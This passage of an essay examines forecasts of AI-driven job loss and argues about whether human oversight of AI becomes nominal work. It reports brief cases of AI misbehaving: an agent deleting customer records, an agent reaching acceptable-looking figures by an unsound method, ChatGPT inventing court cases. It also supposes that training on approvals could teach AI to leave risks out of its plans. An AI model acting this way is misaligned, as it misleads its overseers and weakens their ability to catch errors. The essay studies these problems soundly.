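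Restrepo is therefore not predicting mass unemployment. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks much of today's work may never be automated, because computing power would be better used on bottlenecks such as reducing existential risks.

This implies a ceiling on human checkers' pay once AI can check equally well. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect a task to lose its high wage once its result can be measured. Neither argument covers work that has to come from a person, such as a licensed engineer's legally required signature. Restrepo's result also depends on what Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe as a world with AGI and abundant computing resources.

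*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* gives a simple way to count the jobs left before that point. If AI can do a share β of all tasks, and a job has τ core tasks drawn at random from all tasks, the probability that AI can do the whole job is β^τ. With five core tasks per job, 41% of jobs still need a person when AI can do 90% of tasks, and only 5% do when it can do 99%. In the basic version of this model, total labour income and the number of jobs shrink at the same rate near full automation, so average pay in the remaining jobs need not collapse.

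That would fit a future with a small number of well-paid overseers. But this formula assumes that the tasks AI can do are scattered at random across jobs, which is doubtful. The evidence on neighbouring tasks suggests that they tend to be grouped in the same jobs. If so, AI will be able to do more whole jobs at any given level of ability than the formula implies.

### What AI company leaders predict

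The best-known forecasts of mass displacement come from people who sell AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that there is a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this may be an "intrinsic property" of a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. He wants governments to fund wage insurance and tax incentives for keeping staff, and to provide long-term income support if demand for labour falls permanently. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported in late November his warning that AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

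Others have given shorter deadlines. According to a Fortune headline, Microsoft's AI chief gave AI 18 months to automate all white-collar work. Fortune also published Kahn's (2026) review, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, which recommended an earlier Amodei essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

Predicting that AI will soon do most office work implies an enormous market for AI, which helps a company raise money. But a company preparing to sell shares to the public may prefer to sound reassuring. In notes to *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans cites press coverage of Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, softening their forecasts before planned stock market listings. Amodei denies trying to be a "prophet of doom" and says his warnings are meant to let governments and employers prepare. Outsiders can't easily tell how much these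 financial interests affect the executives' predictions, and the forecasts add little to the arguments behind them.

Anthropic's own economists have been more cautious. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Peter McCrory, who leads the team, as seeing no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. However, payroll data from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by about 11% since late 2022.

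Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published by McCrory's team in September 2026, sets out three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. In the most extreme, AI does nearly all of the knowledge work it is good at, without supervision. National income is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but total labour income barely changes because labour's share falls from about 60% to 45%. Knowledge workers' pay falls by more than 10%. In the other two scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range.

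The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates essentially no new knowledge tasks for people, including new oversight work, so it illustrates the second view but isn't evidence for it. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) is an example of how easily such scenarios turn into headlines about job losses. Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, according to *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Axios, 2026).

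### Why some work resists chaining

Chains are much less useful when the steps that suit AI are scattered. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps, two of which AI does fairly well. Each of these two takes a person 8 units of time without AI, or about 8.6 to get right with AI when handled on its own. If they alternate with steps that AI does badly, the firm uses no AI and the human time is 28 units. If they are adjacent, one check covers both and the total falls to about 24. An exposure score would be 50% in both cases.

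This should protect people whose computer work alternates with things AI can't do, such as nurses who write notes between visits to patients. In the earlier example with the 4-minute middle step, an AI that couldn't do that step would leave 26 minutes of human work instead of 14. But the protection is weaker where a firm can reorder the work, for example by having AI write all the notes at the end of a shift. The model doesn't allow for such reordering. And if AI becomes even moderately reliable at the steps in between, they can become part of the chain, so steps that need a human body or a licence are safer than steps AI just does badly now.

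Some jobs are also hard to split into separate tasks. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) call a job a weak bundle if a firm can cheaply separate a task from the rest of it, and a strong bundle if it can't. AI takes over some of the tasks in a weak bundle, which narrows the human job. In a strong bundle, AI helps with part of the work, but the worker still sells the whole service. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* uses this distinction to argue, in reply to Amodei, that AI may be able to help with every task in an occupation without being able to replace the people in it.

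This reply is strongest where the customer wants one person to handle everything. It is weaker for junior staff, because their tasks are often separate already. An employer who gives a trainee documents to summarise has already separated that task from the senior lawyer's job, and can probably give it to AI instead.

### Errors that the last check can't see

The chain formula assumes that the final check reveals every failure, so that AI keeps trying until the work is right. But an early mistake can be invisible by then. If an agent fetches last year's sales figures instead of this year's, the rest of the analysis may be flawless and the report may read well. Someone who reads only the report might miss the wrong date, which they would have noticed if they had checked the data.

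In the earlier three-step job, AI gets each step right 90% of the time. Suppose checking every step would catch all mistakes, but checking only at the end catches just half of the failed results. With only the final check, about 16% of the work that passes is wrong. Human time also falls from 14 minutes to under 12, because the overseer sends less work back. A firm that measures only hours would conclude that its overseers had become more productive.

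The overseer could trace the result back through the earlier steps, but that takes longer. Demirer and colleagues note that chains would still save time if each extra step added a little to the final check. In this example, where the final check takes 10 minutes, the chain would no longer save time over checking every step if the final check took more than about 24 minutes. Their formula also treats each attempt as independent of the last. If AI fails because it lacks a piece of information, retrying may be useless because it may fail the same way every time.

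Chaining can be profitable despite hidden errors. With the numbers above, the single check saves about 22 minutes per job compared with checking every step, so it is worthwhile unless a wrong result does the firm more harm than losing about two hours and twenty minutes of the worker's time. A mistake in a weekly sales report could do more or less harm than that, while a mistake in the calculations for a footbridge does far more.

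## The view that work changes slowly and employment holds

Demirer and colleagues calculate how few hours of human work a fixed amount of output might need when AI does most of the steps. People who expect employment to hold reply that output won't stay fixed and that new kinds of work will appear. They also expect firms to take decades to reorganise around AI, which would give workers time to adjust.

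### How much more customers would buy

Suppose a translation agency employs 100 people who each translate 2,000 words a day, and AI doubles that to 4,000. If clients still want 200,000 words a day, the agency needs only 50 translators. At 300,000 words it needs 75, at 400,000 it needs all 100, and at 600,000 it needs 150. Employment grows only if sales grow by a larger factor than output per worker.

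Sales usually grow because prices fall, but prices fall by less than output per worker rises. If translators' pay makes up 60% of the agency's costs, doubling their output cuts the cost of a word by 30%, before the agency pays for the AI. For the agency to keep all 100 translators, its sales would have to double after a price cut of at most 30%, which requires a demand elasticity of almost two. Imas's threshold of one applies only where wages are the whole cost.

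Demand can grow far more for some kinds of work than for others. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) contrast software with food. People can eat only so much, so when machines made farm workers more productive, most farm jobs disappeared. But the amount of software has grown about a millionfold, and the number of US programmers went from almost none in 1950 to millions. People now use coding agents to make small, single-use programs that nobody would have paid for before.

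Narayanan (2026) adds the example of translation in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers. Machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. Lawyers may even gain work, because AI makes it easier to file lawsuits.

In other jobs, a lower price brings in little extra work. Car insurance claims depend mostly on the number of crashes, and a household files one tax return a year whatever the accountant charges. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) lists insurance claims clerks among the workers AI can most easily replace. The bank's economists estimate that AI lowered US job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year, after counting about 9,000 jobs a month gained in occupations that AI augments. By that estimate, the gains offset a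 little over a third of the losses, though it doesn't fully count hiring to build data centres.

Narayanan also cites cash machines, which made bank branches cheap enough to run that banks opened many more and employed more tellers. But online banking later gave customers less reason to visit a branch, so growth in demand that protects a job from one technology may not protect it from the next.

### New tasks for people

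Even if demand for existing work runs out, new work may replace it. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's framework separates this from two other effects of technology. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks that each take an equal share of spending, and people do 60 of them. If output is $100 billion, wages come to $60 billion. (These numbers are invented.)

Machines then take over ten of the tasks, leaving people with 50. At the same level of output, people's wages fall to $50 billion, which is the displacement effect. But the machines are also cheaper, which raises output and therefore spending on the tasks people still do. If output rises by 4%, this productivity effect brings wages back to $52 billion. Output would have to rise by 20% to restore them fully, and Acemoglu and colleagues warn that automation can greatly change who earns what while raising productivity only a little.

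Finally, suppose ten new tasks for people replace ten obsolete machine tasks. People again do 60 tasks in 100, and wages reach $62.4 billion. In an earlier version of the model, labour's share of income can stay steady indefinitely if new tasks arrive fast enough to offset automation, but nothing in the model guarantees that they will. In Acemoglu and colleagues' comparison of US worker groups, automation and new tasks together account for 53 to 68% of the differences in how employment changed.

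Workers who lose tasks also compete for other workers' tasks, and Acemoglu and colleagues call the results ripple effects. If AI took over most copywriting, for example, some copywriters would apply for editing jobs, which would hold down editors' pay even if AI couldn't edit.

Overseeing AI may not count as a new task. People checked work before AI, and Acemoglu and colleagues list quality control among the ordinary tasks in making a smartphone. A senior lawyer who checks AI's work instead of a junior lawyer's is doing the same task, though there may be more to check.

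Some oversight work looks new. Somebody has to decide which files and accounts an agent may use, or work out from its logs why it deleted a customer's records. Narayanan gives an example from AI research, where somebody has to test how well agents do legal or journalistic work each time the agents improve, and where this testing is becoming a speciality separate from building the systems. In the task framework, though, a new task raises the demand for labour only if people do it, so people's share of the work doesn't recover if AI takes on the testing as well.

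### Why firms take years to change

Early factories ran on one large steam engine, which drove every machine through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one, left everything else alone, and gained little. The large gains came once they put power wherever they needed it, rearranged the factory around the assembly line, and changed how they trained and hired workers. According to Narayanan, this took 40 years.

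The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. A hypothetical firm has 100 staff who make 100 units a day. In the first year with AI, 15 of them stop production work to clean up data, rewrite procedures and train the others. The remaining 85 each make 5% more than before, so output falls to about 89 units. By the fifth year everyone is back in production and makes 50% more than at the start, so output is 150 units. Official statistics mostly don't count the new procedures as an investment, so measured productivity dips and then climbs steeply, in the shape of a J.

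During the dip, the firm needs all its staff and perhaps more. By the fifth year it could make the original 100 units with 67 people, so whether the other 33 keep their jobs depends on demand. The delay postpones displacement but doesn't by itself prevent it. It also makes early data hard to interpret, because a firm at the bottom of the J looks much like a firm for which AI doesn't work.

Delay can still spare workers a lot of harm. An employer that halves its staff over 20 years has to shrink by 3.4% a year, which it can often do by not replacing people who retire or leave. Halving over three years means cutting 21% a year, and most employers would have to lay people off. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that layoffs also require severance pay, hurt morale and remove the knowledge that lets staff use AI well, so firms have their own reasons to go slowly. Gradual cuts protect people who already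 have jobs more than those looking for their first one.

### AI as a normal technology

This delay is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they aren't predicting a small effect. They argue that AI methods are invented, turned into products and adopted at different speeds. A better model can appear within months, but they expect the effects on the economy to take decades.

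Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes a future in which AI is far more advanced but people and organisations remain in control, and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. They later compared the software engineer of that future to a crane operator, who directs a machine that does all the lifting.

In their 2026 essay on software, they explain why they expect so many operators. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to make, executing it and delivering it, where delivery includes testing the result and answering for it. AI has sped up execution. Engineers still need a deep understanding of the code and the business to decide and deliver, and they can't acquire it in the few minutes it takes to approve a result. Oversight therefore takes much more labour than a single check at the end.

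How much sales must grow to keep everyone employed depends on how much of the work AI does. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly, each engineer could produce at most 1.5 times as much, so sales would have to grow by only 50%. But the studies that Narayanan and Kapoor cite put coding anywhere from 9% to 61% of developers' time. At 61%, sales would have to grow by more than 150%.

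Their claim is about total employment. They expect many individual engineers to lose out, depending on where they work and how senior they are. For more than two decades, US statistics have separated programmers, who mainly handle execution, from software engineers. The number of programming jobs has been shrinking throughout that time, and they pay much less than software engineering jobs.

Narayanan later qualified the view in the July 2026 talk, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance because AI systems start to build better successors. Narayanan still thinks that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, but says that jobs will become radically different and that the slowest stage, in which organisations restructure, has barely begun even in software.

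Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that too much research aims at replacing people and that developers can steer AI towards augmenting them instead. The original essay already combined a prediction with a recommendation. But a forecast of steady employment is less reliable if it depends on researchers and companies changing course.

### What employers expect

Employers also expect a lot of change and little net loss of jobs. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2027*, published on 3 December 2026, is based on a survey of more than 1,500 large employers in 55 economies about their expectations up to 2032. The Forum estimates from their answers that 217 million jobs will appear and 128 million will go, a net gain of 89 million.

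Very little of that gain comes from AI. *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (Gibson, 2026) reports that employers expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million. The Forum's unrounded estimate is a net gain of 0.4 million. Growing working-age populations add 11.2 million. The largest gains are for farm workers, builders and nurses, whose work AI mostly does not affect.

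Employers expect the number of software testers, who check output for a living, to fall by 16%, which weakens the case that checking will be a growing profession. But testers do the kind of checking that software can most easily take over, and their skills are close to those of full-stack engineers, a role that employers expect to grow. The forecast is therefore stronger evidence against routine testing as a source of jobs than against oversight in general.

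Employers know their own plans for the next year or two better than anyone, but they know much less about what AI will be able to do in 2032, and they can't report on jobs at companies that don't exist yet. The firms in the survey employ 24 million people, less than 2% of the workforce to which the World Economic Forum applies the results. For the 2025 edition, described in its *Jobs outlook*, the Forum extended the results to the wider workforce by combining employers' expectations with employment data from the International Labour Organization.

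Employers can also expect more from AI than it currently does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. In another survey, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble.

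The Forum's earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. The oldest one below is reported in Allwork.Space's *WEF expects 23% of jobs will change by 2027 because of AI* (2024).

| Forecast up to | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million |
| 2030 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |
| 2032 | 217 million | 128 million | +89 million |

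The Forum expected a loss of jobs in one forecast and a large gain in the next, though some of the difference may come from which jobs it counted. None of the forecast periods has ended, and the totals will be hard to check even when they do, because national statistics record how many people have jobs but rarely why a job disappeared.

Forecasts about single occupations are easier to check. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group that uses more than 250 AI models, now employs 55% more radiologists than it did then, according to Prospect. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor say that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census: elevator operator. Others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped needing the service.

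### If AI improves faster than firms can change

These precedents all involve technologies that could do only some of what people do. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI couldn't learn any given human task, including managing other AI systems, since companies can pay people to record themselves working and train AI on the recordings. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when machines replaced muscle in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to work that used their brains, and that it's unclear where they would go if AI took over that work too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

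Narayanan replies that the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Firms have to connect AI to their existing systems and give it knowledge that nobody has written down, and regulators have to change rules. AI also has to become reliable. When Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes whether an agent gives the same result each time, improved by only five to ten percentage points.

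This is a good reason to expect a lag, but a weaker reason to expect one that lasts decades. Electricity required new wiring and buildings, whereas an improved model reaches every customer over the internet. AI may also help firms reorganise, for example by writing the code that connects it to their old databases. If AI becomes more reliable, firms may reorganise suddenly, as in the model of AI chains.

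New firms don't have to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor mention investors who buy accounting firms and dental practices and rebuild them around AI. They see this as a possible source of work for software engineers, though it may not work out. Such rebuilding would also let AI spread through an industry before older firms adapt.

The demand argument also weakens if AI learns to decide and deliver as well as execute, because a firm could then meet extra demand with more computing power instead of more staff. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy, whatever AI can do. Liability rules already provide some of this accountability in medicine and engineering, but very few such rules cover software, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example.

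## The view that checking AI is often nominal and makes worse jobs

People who hold the fourth view expect employers to appoint overseers who lack the time, information or authority to overrule the AI, and then to blame them when something goes wrong. They also expect overseeing AI to be dull work. Researchers made much the same argument about automation in power stations and cockpits decades before chatbots.

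### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, described the work left to operators when a computer runs an industrial plant. Designers automate what they can, which leaves the operators mostly to watch the computer and take over if it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at taking over and that nobody can watch well for long.

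Taking over from a computer requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent years watching a computer do this may perform like a beginner again. The computer also tends to fail when something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than on a normal day. The operator also has to know what state the plant is in. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

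Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Owners also often install the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator. Bainbridge called checking those decisions an "impossible task", because the operator can't check them as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

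Bainbridge counted such jobs among the worst, "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to build the skills the responsibility requires. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process back to manual. Workers who had lost the skilled part of their job sometimes insisted on high pay as the last sign of their status, so good pay doesn't prove that a job is still good.

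Not all of this applies to office work. A manager reviewing an AI-written report can often spend an afternoon on it, while the operator of a nuclear reactor may have seconds. Current AI also makes mistakes often enough to keep some reviewers alert, though this will help less as AI improves. But a reviewer's skills can fade in an office just as they do in a control room.

### Taking the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used the term for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the person's.

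One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error, but the managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that clogged and started the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

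In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of the three had mostly flown aircraft that pilots monitor more than they fly. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane, and it crashed within about four minutes, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, though Airbus already knew that these sensors could freeze and had started replacing them. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, no matter how much of the flying software does.

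Elish's third example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for self-driving mode. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and said the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over when needed, might be charged. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Video showed the driver looking down just before the crash, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had given the driver the kind of monitoring task that Bainbridge thought people couldn't sustain.

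Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians had no way to tell, and the public heard about it only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. The article is about public blame more than legal liability, and a few famous disasters can't show how common the pattern is.

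Professionals who sign off AI's work can also face formal penalties. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and it made up several court decisions. A colleague signed the filing without reading the decisions it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, partly because they kept defending the invented cases after the court questioned them. The lawyer who signed was blamed, but both lawyers could have caught the errors, since looking up a case takes minutes.

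### The gap between goal, plan and execution

An AI agent's work is harder to check than a legal citation. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a "goal-plan-execution gap". A user gives an agent a goal, and the agent makes a plan and carries it out with software tools. It can depart from what the user wanted at either step. The user has delegated decisions about how to do the work as well as the work itself.

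Passi and Singh think that overseers need to know what the agent can and can't do, see clearly what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to step in before the damage is done. They found that the companies that build agents concentrate on the ability to step in, because a pause button or an approval prompt is easy to add. But a pause button helps little if the overseer can't tell when to press it.

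Finding out what an agent did can take surprisingly long. In one test that Passi and Singh describe, researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce a one-line answer. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

Checking only the answer can miss a bad method. Passi and Singh spent time with a computational biology lab that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent's figures were within the permitted error, but when the team checked its method, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average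 speed. The same method could have given a badly wrong answer with a different fly.

Even experienced users take shortcuts when checking AI's work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. The developers did a lot to oversee the agents, restricting them in advance, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. But they aimed for "efficient, not perfect" oversight, and some treated code that passed its tests as correct. The interviews suggest that checking can become superficial without anyone deciding that it should. They can't show how common such shortcuts are, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

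### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent asks for permission all day, its user learns to click "approve" without reading. The user also gets less practice at solving problems unaided and gradually loses track of what the agent is doing. This makes the user less likely to notice a serious error or know how to fix it.

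The AI may change as well, because developers often train it on people's reactions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that tired users approve 95% of short, confident plans but only 80% of plans that list their risks. Training on approvals would then favour leaving out the risks, even if the longer plans were safer. Users would approve the next version's plans more readily, though the missing risks would make those plans harder to check.

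Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it. Their evidence for the effects on people comes from studies of other kinds of automation, trials of automation bias, developers' accounts of their own boredom, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a chatbot. A critic could answer that people learned to use search engines sensibly and will learn to use agents too. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions while the user tries to keep up. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Passi helped write all three of these recent works on agents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

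### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

The writer Cory Doctorow puts more of the blame on employers. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025), he asks why some people love working with AI and others hate it. A centaur, in his terms, is a person with a machine as an assistant, and a reverse centaur is a person who works as the machine's assistant, at its pace.

Doctorow's example is a summer reading guide that the US media company Hearst published in 2025. It recommended books that didn't exist. The freelance writer who produced it had used AI, and was deeply embarrassed. The same writer had produced almost all of a 64-page supplement, whereas a journalist who once compiled similar lists as an intern recalled working with two other interns, an experienced editor and a fact-checking department. Doctorow doesn't know whether anyone told the freelancer to use AI, but argues that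 nobody could have done that much work without it, or checked the results properly. On this view, the freelancer's real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes.

Doctorow has had good experiences with AI too. To find a half-remembered quotation, he ran 30 hours of podcasts through a transcription program, searched the text, and checked the wording against the original recording. Nobody had set him a quota or a deadline. In another post, he says that workers are glad to see machines take over boring and dangerous work, but object when employers use the machines against them.

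The supermarket's data analyst could end up on either side of this divide. With an agent, each report takes the analyst 16 hours, six of them for checking, so a 40-hour week allows two and a half reports. If the manager demands three, only three hours and twenty minutes remain to check each one. If the manager demands four, no time remains for checking, even if the manager never told anyone to skip it. The analyst still presents the reports and answers for them.

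### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is addressed to providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name. They have to design a system so that the people who oversee it can:

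- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

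Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This addresses the complaint that overseers lack authority, but it doesn't set a minimum time for each case or limit workload. "Support" might be read to include time, but the full wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 26* also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

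These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

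A 2025 legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the law puts too much weight on providers and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. A bank could warn its loan officers about the bias in training and then give each of them 200 AI decisions a day to approve. The law could also make a moral crumple zone more likely because, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out, how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter if the system causes harm. Most of the checking that office workers do, such as reviewing sales reports or marketing copy, falls outside the high-risk rules.

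### Whether the jobs are worse

The best evidence on job quality comes from *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. It reports that companies using generative AI increasingly ask professional and technical staff to supervise a process instead of carrying it out. The quality of such jobs varies widely. Running complex systems in nuclear power and aerospace is intense work that is widely seen as interesting and well paid. Minding automated machines in factories often pays less, and employers struggle to fill the jobs.

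The MIT researchers see the same range emerging with generative AI. Some people do tedious reviews of AI-written content, while others interpret results and work out what has gone wrong, which is more skilled and engaging work. Some companies use AI to clear away simple tasks that keep people from more valuable work, or to help newcomers do complex work sooner, and both could improve a job. Many employees also have a lot of say in how they use the tools. So the bad jobs Doctorow describes exist, but using AI doesn't inevitably create them. However, companies that let researchers in may be better managed than most, and the researchers don't estimate how many jobs of each kind there are.

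Jobs could also improve if AI took over the parts that people dislike. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 US workers rate 171 tasks from their own occupations. The questions included whether a task felt pointless and whether they did it only for appearances. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording vital signs less so. When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, workers' wish to hand it to AI was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. They also thought such tasks needed less human involvement.

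However, AI may not take the tasks that workers want to lose. Ghia and colleagues cite earlier research, led by Ranjit, which found that the tasks most exposed to AI are often ones that people associate with creativity and making their own decisions. If AI writes the first draft and a person corrects it, the person may have lost the best part of the job. Tasks that feel pointless to workers can also matter to other people. Workers gave high pointlessness scores to processing loan applications and drafting and reviewing legal documents, where a careless check could do a lot of harm.

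A larger survey found that workers are open to some automation but want to stay involved. For Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks. They were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after thinking about job loss and enjoyment. The most common reason, given in 69.4% of positive responses, was freeing up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers were positive about only 17.1% of tasks. On almost half of all the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

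The Stanford researchers also matched the tasks to companies backed by Y Combinator, a large investor in start-ups. About 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate. Both surveys measure what workers want, so they can't show whether anyone's job got better or worse. But together with the start-up data, they give reason to doubt that the market will automatically remove dull work and leave interesting work.

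### Translators as a precedent

Translators were among the first professionals to move from producing work to correcting a machine's version of it, a task the industry calls post-editing. Agencies commonly pay less per word for post-editing than for translating from scratch because they assume it is faster.

Suppose, using invented rates, that a translator used to earn $200 a day by translating 2,000 words at 10 cents each, and an agency now pays 5 cents a word for correcting machine translations. The translator has to correct 4,000 words a day to earn the same. If careful correction allows only 3,000, the translator either earns $150 or checks less carefully. The agency saves money either way, and may not notice the difference in quality until a client complains.

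In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, and the figures don't separate lower rates for post-editing from lost commissions. Still, they help explain why the roughly stable number of translators that Narayanan cites is only partly reassuring, since translators' work can become worse paid without their number falling.

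### Designing a better job

Defenders of oversight reply that employers can give overseers the time, authority and pay they need. Bainbridge cites an early study of industrial operators that supports this. Operators had better health and less stress when the process was easy to control and the information about it was coherent, whether a person or a good automatic system controlled it. They felt a greater sense of achievement when they also had varied work and well-designed controls. These were only correlations, but they suggest that automation doesn't have to make a job miserable.

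Mitchell and colleagues list measures such as having reviewers write down their own view before they see the AI's, moving them between assisted and unassisted work, and not judging them by how much they approve. An employer can also plant known errors in the AI's output. If a reviewer catches only six out of ten, the employer knows roughly how many real errors are getting through and can arrange a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is surveillance, and that employers could use the results to punish people. Passi and Singh want employers to specify who may stop an agent, revoke its access or demand that it redo the work, and to count the checking as part of the job instead of adding it to a full workload.

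Nobody can approve every step an agent takes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring human decisions only for actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse, and relaxing the requirements for agents that prove reliable. This would reduce pointless approvals, but it would also give overseers less practice. Bainbridge warned that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

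The biology lab organised checking well. The project's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, didn't try to read everything the agents did. For a task about how flies walk, Ryo plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A graph like this takes seconds to check, but only a person who knows how flies walk would think of drawing it. An agent that mislabels every video frame by one can still produce a graph that looks fine. The team had time to find such errors because testing agents was its job. An insurance office with a backlog of claims would find this harder. Passi and Singh don't report what anyone in the lab earned.

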